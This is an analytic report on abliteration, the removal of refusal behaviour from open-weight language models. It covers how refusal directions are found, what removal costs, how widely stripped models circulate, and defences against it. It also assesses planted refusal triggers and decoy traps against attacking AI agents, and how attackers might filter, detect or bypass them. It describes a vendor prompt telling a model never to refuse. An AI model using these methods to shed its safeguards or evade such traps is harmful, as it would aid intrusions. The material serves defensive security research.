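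Abliteration exploits a pattern in a model's internal activity. As the model processes text, each layer produces a list of thousands of numbers, which researchers treat as a point in a space with that many dimensions. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, averaged a model's activity on harmful instructions and on harmless ones. The difference between the two averages gives a direction in that space. They found such a direction in each of 13 open-weight models with up to 72 billion *parameters* (the weights, whose number is the usual measure of a model's size).

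Erasing the part of a model's activity along this direction largely stopped the model from refusing harmful requests, and adding activity along it made the model refuse harmless ones. Asked to list the physical benefits of yoga, one model declined, saying yoga could be dangerous. These results show that the models needed the direction to refuse and that adding activity along it was enough to cause a refusal. A permanent edit to the weights has the same effect as erasing the activity each time the model runs.

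*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) later identified separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, all sharing a core. Hadetskyi and colleagues found that refusal is spread across many layers, especially in the largest models. Refusals can still be removed despite this complexity, which also means that someone can remove refusals on one subject and leave many of the others. This matters when a defender chooses a trigger's subject.

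### What removal costs

Removing refusals already took little money or data in 2023. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), Lermen and colleagues reversed the safety training of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model for under $200 of computing, and Yang and colleagues undid a model's safety training with about a hundred examples. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) reports that, by 2025, the UK AI Security Institute had found that a few dozen examples and a few minutes could be enough.

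Abliteration takes a similar amount of effort. Young (2025), in *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods*, tried four methods on 16 models with roughly 7 to 15 billion parameters, though not every method ran on every model. The quickest method took about two minutes per model. The slowest, an automated search for the best edit, took 33 to 109 minutes on a data-centre processor. Hadetskyi and colleagues studied 24 models with up to a trillion parameters, using about 600 processor-hours in total. At rental prices of a few dollars an hour, the whole study would cost a few thousand dollars at most.

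Most attackers don't need to pay even this much, because they can download a model that someone else has already stripped of its refusals. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted 3,471 original stripped models published between January 2024 and March 2026. Output rose from about 89 a month to about 338 after an automated tool made the job much easier in late 2025. Other people had repackaged each original an average of 2.4 times, usually in a compressed form for ordinary computers, so a model tends to remain available even if its first publisher deletes it. In July 2026, the main public repository held more than 6,500 models labelled as having had their safeguards removed, according to Stokel-Walker's *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (2026).

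Many of these models are small enough to run on a laptop; 41% of the entries in 10a Labs' data have three to eight billion parameters. But people also strip refusals from capable models, and quickly. On 31 August 2026, a start-up launched a stripped version of GLM-5.3, which its Chinese developer had released earlier that month, according to 商傳媒's *AI安全擔憂之際 Abliteration反其道推「不說不」模型* (2026). The previous version, GLM 5.2, was one of the five capable attackers in Tracebit's July test. The start-up advertises the stripped model for offensive hacking, among other uses, but says it still won't write about self-harm or child sexual abuse. So even a model sold for its willingness to comply can keep some refusals, though a defender would have good reasons not to store text on either subject.

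A defender should therefore assume that a version of any popular open-weight model with its refusals removed will exist within about a month of the model's release. For the largest models, the main remaining cost is the hardware to run them, and an attacker can avoid that cost if someone rents out access to the modified model.

### How far refusals fall

In a 2025 comparison, Young used the automated search to remove refusals from eight models, which then still refused between two and 54 of 100 harmful requests. These counts probably understate how well removal worked. Young's software counted a reply as a refusal if it contained words such as "illegal" or "sorry", but some edited models gave a warning and then answered. In a check on 900 replies, this keyword method classed 72% as non-refusals, while a trained classifier classed 96% that way.

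A year later, *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) compared older and newer releases from the same model families. Young applied four or five removal methods to each model, then tested the edited models on 972 harmful requests that had not been used to choose the edits. A separate AI model judged the replies. Results varied widely between methods. On Gemma-4-31B, one method left the refusal rate at 90% and another cut it to 0.6%. Since an attacker can keep whichever edit works best, the table shows the lowest refusal rate for each model.

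| Older release | Refused before | Refused after | Newer release | Refused before | Refused after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 76.8% | 3.9% | Qwen3.8-27B | 89.9% | 14.0% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 88.3% | 26.6% | Gemma-4-31B | 89.3% | 0.6% |
| OLMo-2-32B | 83.2% | 3.6% | Olmo-3.1-32B | 84.1% | 10.8% |
| Mistral-Small-2409 | 55.7% | 3.7% | Mistral-Small-3.2 | 73.6% | 4.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.1% | 4.7% | Qwen3.5-4B | 88.5% | 18.0% |

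Young found no uniform trend towards newer models resisting the original technique, although some developers of removal methods had reported such resistance. Three of the newer releases kept somewhat more refusals than their predecessors, but the differences are not much larger than chance variation. When he repeated the edits on the two smallest models with a different random starting point, the refusal rate typically changed by about nine points.

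An attacker could get refusal rates lower than any in the table. Young gave each method a fixed amount of searching and limited how far the edit could change the model's behaviour on harmless requests. People who publish models with their refusals removed don't have to follow these limits. One such version of Qwen3.8-27B refused only 1.4% of the same requests, and one of Olmo-3.1-32B refused 0.7%.

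Refusals are not consistently harder to remove from larger models. Hadetskyi and colleagues applied one standard recipe to 24 models and found that the type of safety training and the model's architecture predicted the outcome better than size did. The recipe failed completely on Mistral-Large and GLM 4.7, while several other models lost refusals on every subject. But resistance to one recipe is weak evidence that a model's refusals are hard to remove, because the choice of method mattered so much in Young's tests.

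In a pilot benchmark reported in July 2026, the counter-terrorism organisation Tech Against Terrorism found that two stripped models complied with 89% and 100% of requests for help with terrorism or violent extremism. The pilot also showed that refusals can be unreliable before anyone removes them. Across all 27 models tested, only 57% of responses were full refusals. Compliance rose from 17% to 42% when the testers kept the technical content of a request but changed its stated purpose from causing harm to research. An attacker who can get help by using a plausible cover story may not bother to strip the model, so a trigger on an unrelated subject could still work.

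### What refusal rates can tell a defender about triggers

These studies measured how models respond to harmful requests from a user, whereas an agent comes across a refusal trigger in the middle of another job, without being asked to do anything with it. The unmodified Qwen3.8-27B refused 89.9% of Young's requests, yet it carried on after reading Tracebit's refusal triggers. A high refusal rate is therefore a poor guide to *s*, the chance that reading the trigger stops the agent for good. A very low rate is more informative, because a model that answers 99% of direct requests on forbidden subjects has very little trained refusal left for planted text to set off.

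How easily refusals can be removed also depends on their subject. Hadetskyi and colleagues, who work for a company that wants unrestricted models for authorised hacking, tried to remove only the cybersecurity refusals from Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model. On their own test questions, the refusal rate for cybersecurity fell from 100% to 7%, while the rate for explicit content stayed at 100%. The edit was less effective on questions from established benchmarks, where refusals about cybercrime fell from 88% to 51%. Refusals about chemical and biological weapons fell only from 100% to 88%.

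This version of Kimi K2 would help an attacker with more hacking requests but still refuse most direct requests about biological weapons. This supports Tracebit's decision to avoid hacking as a subject for its triggers. Avoiding it may make little difference in practice, because Hadetskyi and colleagues report that the stripped versions of Kimi K2 already publicly available refuse at most 20% of requests on any subject. An attacker who knows about refusal triggers would also have a reason to prefer one of those versions.

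### What the edited model can still do

Removing refusals usually reduces a model's general ability only slightly. Across 42 edited models in Young's 2026 study, the average score on five tests of knowledge, reasoning, instruction-following and programming changed by between −4.2 and +0.9 points. The public versions of Qwen3.8-27B and Olmo-3.1-32B stayed within one point of the originals. Hadetskyi and colleagues tested only general knowledge and found losses of at most 2.8 points.

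Some edits that remove refusals seriously damage a model's other abilities. In Young's 2025 comparison, one method lowered Yi-1.5-9B's score on school mathematics problems from 70.9% to 52.1%, but another raised it to 72.4%. In 2026, one variant of an edit to Gemma-4-31B lowered the model's score on a programming test by 53 points. Defenders can't rely on this damage, because an attacker can test several versions and discard the bad ones.

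Abliteration may also have subtler side effects. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (2026) gave original and abliterated models from two families a decision task that contained nothing to refuse. The abliterated models were more optimistic in both families, but their stated confidence rose in one and fell in the other. This suggests that abliteration changes more than refusal. It is hard to know whether these changes would help or hinder an attacking agent, which has to judge whether a password is real or a decoy.

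A model can keep its general ability after its refusals are removed without gaining harmful ability. In Young's 2026 study, a classifier judged only 75% of the edited models' non-refusals to be harmful. Young also describes an earlier experiment in which abliteration raised a model's unsafe compliance from 10% to 47% but its score on security tasks only from 46% to 50%. In another, coding models whose refusals had been removed agreed to insert vulnerabilities into software, but their success rate depended on their size. Tech Against Terrorism's figures of 89% and 100% also measure compliance, not whether the help was accurate or useful.

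Abliteration therefore makes a model's existing ability available without adding much to it, so a weak model remains a weak attacker. The larger danger to a defender is a strong open-weight model that loses its refusals and keeps its skill. Measurements of general ability suggest that this is the usual result, but they do not cover long attacks. Tests of abliterated models inside a realistic network, which Tracebit has begun to run, are better evidence of how the models perform in those attacks.

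### Training that makes refusals harder to remove

Developers can try to make refusals more durable. In *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks* (2025), Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues suspected that ordinary refusals are easy to isolate because they are short and alike. They trained three small models to give *extended refusals*, which describe the topic neutrally, decline the request and explain why.

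| Model | Refusals after abliteration, ordinary training | Refusals after abliteration, extended-refusal training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 20.7% | 92.7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 15.1% | 90.9% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 13.6% | 96.7% |

The training itself lowered scores on a general knowledge test by about one point or less. Abliteration then did more damage than usual. The Llama model's knowledge score fell by another 4.6 points, and 11% of its replies were no longer coherent. This is desirable, since an attacker who persists ends up with a worse model. But the largest of the three models had seven billion parameters, and Abu Shairah and colleagues tested only an attack that removes a single direction.

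Resistance to abliteration may not extend to fine-tuning. Proud and Fram (2026), in *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*, used a different method to harden a model's refusals. After abliteration, the hardened versions still refused at least 89% of the target questions, while versions with ordinary training refused none. Fine-tuning then cut refusals to 20% or less in all six versions by the first measurement. Before that measurement, the hardened versions may have resisted fine-tuning slightly longer than the others, but not long enough to inconvenience an attacker.

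*Tamper-resistant training* has the opposite weakness. It prepares a model for hostile fine-tuning, for instance by simulating such attacks during training or by making harmful fine-tuning damage the model's general ability. Kuo and colleagues applied one method of each kind to a Llama model with eight billion parameters and then abliterated it. With the method that makes harmful fine-tuning damage general ability, harmful answers rose from at most 2% to between 73% and 96% on three benchmarks. With the method that simulates attacks, they rose less, from 5% to 26% on one benchmark and from 4% to 62% on another.

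Those figures somewhat overstate the attacker's chances, because Kuo and colleagues counted a success if any of 96 versions of the edit produced a harmful answer. But an attacker could realistically search over versions, and the ten most promising ones achieved about 85% of the full effect on average. Adding abliteration to the attacks used in training reduced the success rates by only 10% to 20%.

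A developer has to choose a defence before releasing the model, whereas attackers can keep trying new methods on a copy that never changes. Young's 2026 review lists several other defences with impressive results against standard abliteration, but warns that those built around a refusal direction may lose value as attackers adopt methods that don't look for one. He also describes a defence that lets an attacker remove refusals but makes most of the model's answers to dangerous requests false. That might protect the public, but it would not help someone who wants planted text to stop the model.

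### Leaving dangerous material out of training

A developer can also try to keep a model from learning dangerous skills in the first place. If this works, an attacker who removes the model's refusals still has to teach it those skills, which takes suitable data, expertise and computing power. The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* cites evidence that filtering harmful subjects out of the initial training data prevents misuse more robustly than other methods, though it describes safeguards for open-weight models as immature overall.

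Removing a skill afterwards works much less well. Proud and Fram tried to make a model forget the programming language Perl without harming its other programming skills. They succeeded in all five runs that edited a single layer, but fine-tuning on eight examples then restored at least half the lost performance each time. They also trained models to refuse geography questions. The models refused all 159 questions when asked directly, but picked the right answer about 91% of the time when they had to judge a list of candidate answers that included it.

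Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model, in October 2026. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, by the technology news site The Next Web, reports that the company filtered material on cyberattacks out of the training data, which lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The model it replaced scored 33%, so the filtered model is still far better at hacking. Part of the reason may be that hacking draws on ordinary programming and system administration, which a developer can't leave out without making the model useless for legitimate work.

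Filtering training data gives a defender no refusal to trigger, because a model has to recognise a subject to refuse it, and filtering only leaves a gap in the model's knowledge. If Kimi K3.1 Pro lacks some technique, it will probably try something else or make a mistake, and then continue the attack. A decoy containing text about hacking would not stop it merely because the developer had removed similar text from its training data. The model may still refuse to discuss biological weapons, but only if Moonshot trained it to, and an attacker could remove that refusal in the usual ways.

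Filtering lowers *L*, the damage from an uninterrupted attack, in the earlier formula for expected loss, (1 − *rs*)*L*, but doesn't change *s*. If damage were proportional to the hacking score, the drop from 90.5% to 81% would reduce expected loss by about a tenth. A trigger that the agent read in time in 90% of attacks, and that stopped it in 90% of those cases, would reduce expected loss by 81%. But the trigger would have no benefit if an attacker removed the model's refusals, while filtering would keep much of its benefit.

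### Closed models

Attackers can't abliterate a closed model, but they may be able to fine-tune it, because some developers let customers do so through an online interface. The customer uploads examples, and the developer trains a private version and runs it on its own servers. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* describes how Zhan and colleagues used such an interface to remove a closed model's protections. *The Open-Weight Paradox* cites a similar result for GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old OpenAI model, and argues that the risk extends to any model that customers can fine-tune.

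The *International AI Safety Report 2026* nevertheless concludes that safeguards are much easier to remove from open-weight models. When fine-tuning happens on the developer's servers, the developer can inspect the examples, test the new version's refusals before the customer can use it, and close the account later if something goes wrong. It can also keep applying its runtime checks to the fine-tuned version, so a refusal trigger that sets off one of these checks might still halt an attack.

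For a closed model, a defender needs to know whether the developer offers fine-tuning and whether the same checks apply to fine-tuned versions. A defender can't learn either of these by testing the standard version. Without an account that allows fine-tuning, they would have to rely on the developer's documentation or ask the developer.

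## Judging how attackers will respond

Removing a model's refusals costs little, but a defender can't predict from that alone what attackers will do when a refusal trigger stops one of their agents. Most attackers want access or money and will carry on with whichever option has the smallest drawbacks for them. The options differ in how much time and money they take, and in how much hacking ability the attacker gives up.

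| Response | Main cost to the attacker | Ability lost |
|---|---|---|
| Start again and avoid the decoy | Time, after the defender has already had an alert | None |
| Filter what the agent reads | Slower, dearer runs | Some, if the filter discards real information |
| Move to another host | Little, for an open-weight model | None, if the model stays the same |
| Use a stripped model | Hardware, or rent for someone else's copy | The gap between that model and the best closed one |
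| Bring in a person | Working time | Speed, and the number of targets attacked at once |

### Restarting or changing host

Restarting is probably the first thing most attackers would try, because their tools already handle failures routinely. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) lists rapid changes to failed requests among the signs of an AI-run attack. According to Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026), Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) thinks these tools learn from failures instantly and are cheap to run at scale.

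A second run takes only some model time. The attacker's bigger problem is that the canary has alerted the defender. If the defender revokes the stolen credentials quickly, the second run fails even if it avoids the decoy. If nobody looks at the alert until morning, the trigger has only delayed the attack. Tracebit's July results describe single runs, so they don't show how often a second attempt would succeed.

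An attacker who uses an open-weight model can also change host easily. Greig (2026), in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’*, reports that the attack framework ARTEX can turn any large language model into a hacking tool. Its users therefore aren't tied to one supplier. But changing host only removes the old host's runtime checks, and the model keeps its trained refusals.

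Some attackers buy access from illegal resellers instead. If a reseller simply passes requests on to a closed model's own service, the developer's checks still apply and a trigger may still work. The buyer mainly gets a lower price and is less directly tied to the account that the developer might close.

### Filtering what the agent reads

Lee and Park's main tests of AutoGuard assumed that the attacker didn't know about the hidden text. In those tests, AutoGuard cut the average success rate of attacks from 78% to 9.1%. They then tested an attacker who knew about the text and used a second model to remove suspicious messages from every web page before the agent read it. Attacks succeeded 79% of the time when the task was to collect personal details and 84% when it was to write divisive comments, so filtering undid almost all of AutoGuard's effect. With filtering, each page took about 3.1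 times as long and cost 32% more.

Lee and Park argue that the extra cost is still a deterrent, because an attacker can't know in advance which pages contain the text and has to filter them all. The numbers make this look weak. If attacking a page normally costs one unit, a success costs about 1.3 units on undefended pages and 11 on defended ones. With the filter, it costs about 1.7. If a share *d* of pages carry the text, filtering gives more successes per unit of cost when

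0.78 − 0.69*d* < 0.79 / 1.32 ≈ 0.60

which is true once *d* is above roughly a quarter. This is a rough estimate, since it mixes results from different tasks and ignores the delay.

The delay hardly matters to someone posting comments, but it could matter more than the money to someone breaking into a cloud account that contains canaries. If filtering slowed the whole attack by a factor of 3.1, the eight-minute head start from Tracebit's canaries would grow to about 25 minutes. The real slowdown would be smaller, because part of the attack is spent running commands, which filtering wouldn't slow.

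Lee and Park also tested a counter-measure that disguised the useful content of a page to resemble the text the filter was removing, while human visitors still saw the normal version. The filter then deleted the personal details as well, and the attack's success rate fell to 8%.

In the comment-writing task, the attack still succeeded 97% of the time. The filter deleted the whole news article, but the agent wrote hostile comments anyway, using information about the politician from the model's training. Lee and Park consider this a partial success because the comments were unrelated to the article. A news site might disagree, since its comment section could still fill with generic abuse.

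The counter-measure can protect information that an attacker wants to read, but not a place where an attacker wants to write. It would also be hard to apply to stored passwords, because every company program that reads them would need a way to undo the disguise.

### Making the agent suspicious

An attacker can also try to make the agent recognise traps and avoid them, instead of cleaning the text. Ayzenshteyn and colleagues tested several versions of this against CHeaT, using an agent that ran on GPT-4o. They prepared 2,000 examples of data an agent might encounter, half of which contained traps, and tested the attackers on reworded versions of the same examples, which is an easier test than a real attacker would face. They measured how often the traps still worked and how often the agent rejected harmless data.

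| Attacker's adaptation | Traps still worked | Harmless data rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.9% | Not measured |
| Extracts from the CHeaT paper | 78.1% | 8.8% |
| Examples of similar traps | 74.0% | 8.1% |
| Simple text classifier | 70.4% | 5.8% |
| Language-model classifier | 5.0% | 66.1% |
| Fine-tuned attack model | 10.7% | 49.2% |
| Instructions describing the traps | 1.0% | 94.1% |
| Majority vote of several detectors | 14.2% | 25.1% |

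The adaptations that rejected little harmless data barely weakened the defence, and those that defeated most traps worked by making the agent treat nearly all data as suspect. Another version, with a general-purpose protective prompt, cut the traps' success rate to 0.35% but rejected 99% of harmless data. Such an agent is useless to an attacker because it rejects the real passwords and weaknesses it was sent to find.

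The majority vote was the best compromise, but its 25% false-alarm rate would still hinder an attack. If an attack depends on five genuine pieces of information and has no other route, the chance that the agent accepts all five is 0.75⁵, or about 24%. Ayzenshteyn and colleagues also calculate that ten traps would stop this agent 78% of the time, using 1 − (1 − 0.142)¹⁰. Like their five-trap estimate, this doesn't hold for copies of one refusal trigger.

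These results are less encouraging for refusal triggers than for CHeaT as a whole. Most of CHeaT's traps are false leads, such as fake passwords, which work because they resemble real data. A passage about dangerous pathogens in a password store doesn't look like anything an attacker wants, so an agent could probably learn to discard it with far fewer false alarms. The defender could make the passage only somewhat less conspicuous, because a model or filter still has to recognise the subject and react. GPT-4o is also an old model, and newer ones may be better at telling traps from real data.

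### Bringing in a person

Ayzenshteyn and colleagues model an attack in which no human helps an agent that gets stuck, because helping would lose the speed that made the agent worth using. They expect minor obstacles to deter some opportunistic attackers and to force persistent ones to spend human time.

Attacks by people do seem to be slower. Sophos' *Ungentlemanly behavior* analyses 15 intrusions by partners of The Gentlemen, a ransomware group, and finds clear signs of people working by hand. In one case, the intruder tried three programs for copying out data and kept adjusting the settings. The median time from the first activity Sophos saw to the release of the ransomware was about two days. By contrast, according to the FBI alert that Greig describes, some ARTEX intrusions went from initial targeting to privileged access in under three hours. The two measurements have different end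 points, but they suggest that forcing an attacker back to manual work could give the defender many more hours.

However, many of these attackers already have a person who can deal with an occasional stopped agent with little effort. According to ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026), people still choose the targets of AI-run attacks and supervise the runs. Suppose a group attacks 1,000 targets a week and each stopped run takes 15 minutes to sort out. If triggers stop 2% of the runs, the group spends five hours a week on them. If triggers stop half, it spends 125 hours and would need to hire people or switch to another AI model.

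### When a stripped model is worth using

Suppose an attacker has to choose one model for a whole campaign. A share *d* of the targets contain refusal triggers, and the attacker can't tell which ones. A model that refuses succeeds against a fraction *h* of undefended targets and a fraction *b* of defended ones. A stripped model, which the triggers don't affect, succeeds against a fraction *u* of all targets. With the refusing model, the attacker's average success rate is

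(1 − *d*)*h* + *db* = *h* − *d*(*h* − *b*)

If costs are equal, switching to the stripped model pays once *u* is higher than this, which means

*d* > (*h* − *u*) / (*h* − *b*)

For Claude Opus 4.8 and administrator access, Tracebit's July test gives *h* = 0.93 and *b* = 0.

| Stripped model's success rate, *u* | Share of defended targets above which switching pays |
|---|---|
| 2.3% | 98% |
| 50% | 46% |
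| 64% | 31% |
| 80% | 14% |

The 2.3% comes from a separate test of models that don't refuse. The 64% is the rate for an unmodified GLM 5.2 in Tracebit's undefended account, used here as a guess at what a good stripped version might achieve. The other two figures are invented. Because the inputs come from different tests, the results only illustrate the logic. An attacker whose only alternative is a very weak stripped model would keep using Opus even if nearly every target had a trigger, while one with a good stripped model would switch to it when fewer than a third of targets had one.

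The threshold depends heavily on *h*, and 93% is probably too high for a real intruder, who wouldn't have Tracebit's exemption from Anthropic's restrictions on hacking. If those restrictions cut *h* to 70%, the threshold for a stripped model with a 64% success rate would fall from 31% to about 9%. But an attacker should never switch to a model that succeeds less often than *b*. Averaged over Tracebit's five models, *h* was 57% and *b* was 5%, so a stripped model that succeeded 2.3% of the time wouldn't be worth using even if every target had a trigger.

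If the stripped model costs an extra *k* per target, as a fraction of what a success is worth, the threshold becomes (*h* − *u* + *k*)/(*h* − *b*). If the stripped model instead saves $10 per target and a success is worth $1,000, *k* is −0.01 and the threshold falls by about one percentage point. So model prices should have little influence on attackers who expect large ransoms.

In the same model, the attacker's success rate falls as more targets adopt triggers, but only until it reaches *u*. The attacker then switches to agents that don't refuse, and further triggers make no difference. With *u* at 64%, triggers on every target would only reduce the success rate from 93% to 64%. The switch would also remove the earliest adopters' protection, so each company that plants a trigger makes the defence slightly less durable for the others.

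A real attacker could keep a stripped model in reserve and use it only when the first model stops. If *b* is zero, the average success rate is (1 − *d*)*h* + *du*, which is higher than with either model alone whenever *u* is above zero and below *h*. There is no threshold in this case, so even rare triggers could make the reserve worthwhile. The defender's main protection is the alert. If it locks out half of these intruders before the second model starts, a reserve model with a 64% success rate succeeds against only 32% of defended targets.

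A stripped model can still obey planted instructions, which would lower *u* on defended targets. When Lee and Park tested AutoGuard on a stripped Llama model, the attack success rate was zero in two of the three tasks and fell from 86% to 23% in the third.

### How much ability the attacker gives up

Removing refusals usually does little damage to a model's general ability, so an attacker who switches to an open-weight model mainly gives up the extra ability of the best closed model. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures this gap by finding when a publicly available closed model first matched an open-weight model's score on a general index. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, against 368 for Claude Fable 5.2. A closed model had first reached 337 only 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was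 177 days behind.

The gap in hacking ability seems longer. Because of Moonshot's data filtering, Kimi K3.1 Pro's general score may overstate its usefulness to an attacker. In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute, AISI, estimated that GLM-5.2 was four to seven months behind the best closed models at hacking. Earlier open-weight models had been six to ten months behind. Barry estimates in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, is six to seven months behind. The US government's testing centre, CAISI, also judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models.

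Whether being half a year behind the best models matters depends on the target. Martin reports that none of the weaknesses the NCSC has seen attackers exploit with these tools are new, and that ordinary good practice would prevent nearly all of the incidents. Against a company with an unpatched server and a forgotten key, the best model from half a year ago is probably good enough. For work in general, Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that closed models have an advantage on tasks that take eight to twelve hours, but that open and closed models can both do shorter ones. Open-weight models are also much cheaper to run, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*.

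For poorly protected targets, then, *u* may already be close to *h*, so a few triggers would be enough to make switching worthwhile. Attackers have more reason to use the best closed model against a well-protected network, so a trigger there is more likely to reach a model that refuses. Open-weight models will soon be as capable as today's closed ones, so this advantage will shrink unless the network's protection keeps improving.

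### How protection shrinks as attackers switch

If triggers stop 90% of attacks by models that refuse, and such models carry out 60% of all attacks, the triggers stop 54% of all attacks (0.9 × 0.6). If those models' share falls to 20%, the triggers stop 18%. A defender who only repeats the original test would not notice the decline, because the triggers' measured stop rate would still be 90%.

These figures count all attacks equally, including those that would have failed anyway. Suppose models that refuse would succeed against 93% of undefended targets, and models stripped of refusals against 50%. If models that refuse carry out 20% of attacks, they account for about 32% of successful attacks. Triggers would then prevent about 29% of successful attacks rather than 18%. So triggers keep somewhat more of their value if the attackers who still use refusing models are the most dangerous.

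### Which models attackers use

Leaked chats that became public in May 2026 give an unusually detailed view of one criminal group, The Gentlemen. Check Point, a security firm, reports that the group used AI coding assistants, including DeepSeek and Qwen, and that its administrator built a control panel in three days with their help. According to KELA (2026), another security firm, he also warned that people still had to understand AI output and correct it manually.

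The group also had models stripped of their refusals. Ransom-ISAC's timeline shows members sharing an uncensored version of Qwen in April 2026 and renting a graphics processor to analyse data. Security Affairs' *Infostealers, AI, and a 90% Affiliate Cut Fuel The Gentlemen group's Rise* says members discussed using such models for coding and for working through hundreds of gigabytes of stolen files. But the group did not give up closed models. According to Vectra AI, the same chats mention using GPT and Claude to write ransom negotiations.

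This is good evidence that stripped models had reached ordinary criminals by spring 2026. Tracebit didn't publish its triggers until July, so the group can't have been responding to them. More likely, its members wanted models that would accept their own requests. If many attackers drop refusing models for that reason, their choice won't depend much on what share of targets is defended, and triggers could become less effective even while they are rare.

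The Gentlemen are much weaker evidence about attacking agents. The chats describe using AI for coding, sorting data and writing messages, and Sophos found that people carried out the intrusions by hand. A refusal trigger would not have stopped a person from typing commands. It might have interrupted a model sorting stolen files, but only after the theft.

More recent reports do concern agents. The NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (November 2026) describes a rise in AI-run attacks that the agency had observed since September. Martin quotes the agency as attributing the low cost of these attacks to attack frameworks combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". Either source could still supply models that refuse. An attacker might rent an unmodified open-weight model from a Chinese host whose filter reacts to Tracebit's triggers, or buy resold access to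 Claude.

Counts of attack tools don't settle the question either. In *ARTEX*, Lake (2026) found 1,465 machines with exposed ARTEX installations, and ThreatRoundup cites a count of 8,427 exposed control consoles between June and November, some of which belonged to researchers and authorised testers. Neither figure shows which models the tools were using, and the FBI's December notice doesn't name any.

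There seem to be no published figures on what share of attacking agents use models that refuse, so a defender can't tell whether 60% or 20% is closer. It is safer to plan for the lower figure, because a company that guesses too high may leave itself open to an intrusion. If the guess turns out to be too low, the company will have done some extra security work that it probably needed anyway.

### Moving on to other targets

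Stopping an attack on one company may just send the attacker to another. Attackers who target whichever organisations they can get into lose little by abandoning one. Sophos found that The Gentlemen's victims came from many sectors, which suggests that the group's partners choose targets this way. The group had listed 683 victims by the end of July 2026, 169 of them that month.

The company that planted the trigger benefits just as much whether or not the attackers move on to another victim. The effect on everyone else depends on what limits the number of attacks. If a group has more potential victims than its members have time to attack, stopping one attack frees time for another, and the total may hardly change. If the group's agents are already attacking every system they can reach, most stopped attacks won't be replaced by others. Agents probably push attackers towards the second situation.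 The FBI alert in Greig says ARTEX lets people with little expertise attack many targets at once.

Hidden triggers may also protect companies that don't have them. Attackers can't tell which targets have triggers, so every target carries some risk of a wasted run and an alert. But the same uncertainty encourages attackers to switch to models with their refusals removed, which makes triggers less effective for the companies that rely on them. Finding out which effect is larger would require data on what attackers do after a trigger stops them, and nobody appears to have published any.

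### Complacency

A defender's own decisions can also remove the benefit. With triggers that stop 90% of attacks by models that refuse, the expected loss is 0.46*L* if such models carry out 60% of attacks and 0.82*L* if they carry out 20%. *L* is again the damage from an uninterrupted attack.

Suppose the company feels safer and postpones other security work, so that *L* doubles. Its expected loss becomes 0.92 times the original *L* in the first case, which is barely better than having no trigger. In the second case it becomes 1.64 times the original *L*, so planting the trigger has left the company much worse off. At a 20% share, a rise in *L* of about 22% is enough to cancel the trigger's benefit.

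There seems to be no published evidence on whether companies that plant triggers neglect other controls. Whenever a company postpones a fix, it can check its own behaviour by asking whether it would have done so without the trigger.

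## Protecting systems from models that do not refuse

In August 2026, Schneier objected that refusal triggers work only on agents with guardrails, and the supply of models stripped of them keeps growing. *Ghost Hunt*, by Harabor, Ye and colleagues, reported in November that over 9,000 models on the public repository Hugging Face had "abliterated" in their names.

Schneier is right about refusal itself, since planted text can't set off a refusal that someone has removed. But planted text might stop a model in some other way, and using a model stripped of its refusals might put attackers at a disadvantage. A commenter on his post suggested that models without guardrails could be even easier to subvert with planted instructions. Help Net Security's *“Context bombs” can frustrate AI-driven attacks, researchers found* (2026) noted in July that Tracebit had not yet tested its triggers on stripped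 models or measured how well those models attack.

### Tracebit's test of a stripped model

In September, Tracebit compared Qwen3.8-27B with a stripped version published by Blackfrost AI. Both carried on past the July triggers. Tracebit then planted a forged instruction telling the agent to halt, which stopped both versions in "initial tests".

Tracebit's summary of its findings does not give the number of runs behind the halting result. The 82 runs it mentions come from a separate comparison of how well the two versions attack. A few successes would prove little. If the instruction worked in three runs out of three, it could still plausibly fail 63% of the time, by the same formula as before. The halting instruction is promising, but its success rate will remain unknown until Tracebit or someone else reports a larger test.

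The 82 attack runs produced a surprising result:

| | Original Qwen3.8-27B | Stripped builds |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that reached administrator access | 20.5% | 2.3% |
| Time to first critical action | 13.5 minutes | 28.4 and 29.9 minutes |

These percentages fit only one division of 82 runs, in which the original succeeded in 8 of 39 and the stripped builds in 1 of 43. If the two were equally good attackers, a gap this large would occur by chance in about one experiment in a hundred. So the difference is probably real, but its size is uncertain, because the stripped builds' true success rate could plausibly be as high as 11%.

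### Why the stripped builds may have done worse

In this study, both the original model and the abliterated model ignored the July triggers, so abliteration did not cause the triggers to fail.

The other explanation is that abliteration made the model a worse hacker. It may have, but Blackfrost changed more than the weights. Its release includes default instructions that tell the model to treat the operator as its sole authority, never refuse a request and leave out safety warnings. These could change how an agent plans, or distract it during a long task. Blackfrost also distributes the model in a file format often used for compressed weights. If the original was less compressed, that alone could account for some of the gap. Tracebit accepts that it can't attribute the gap to abliteration alone.

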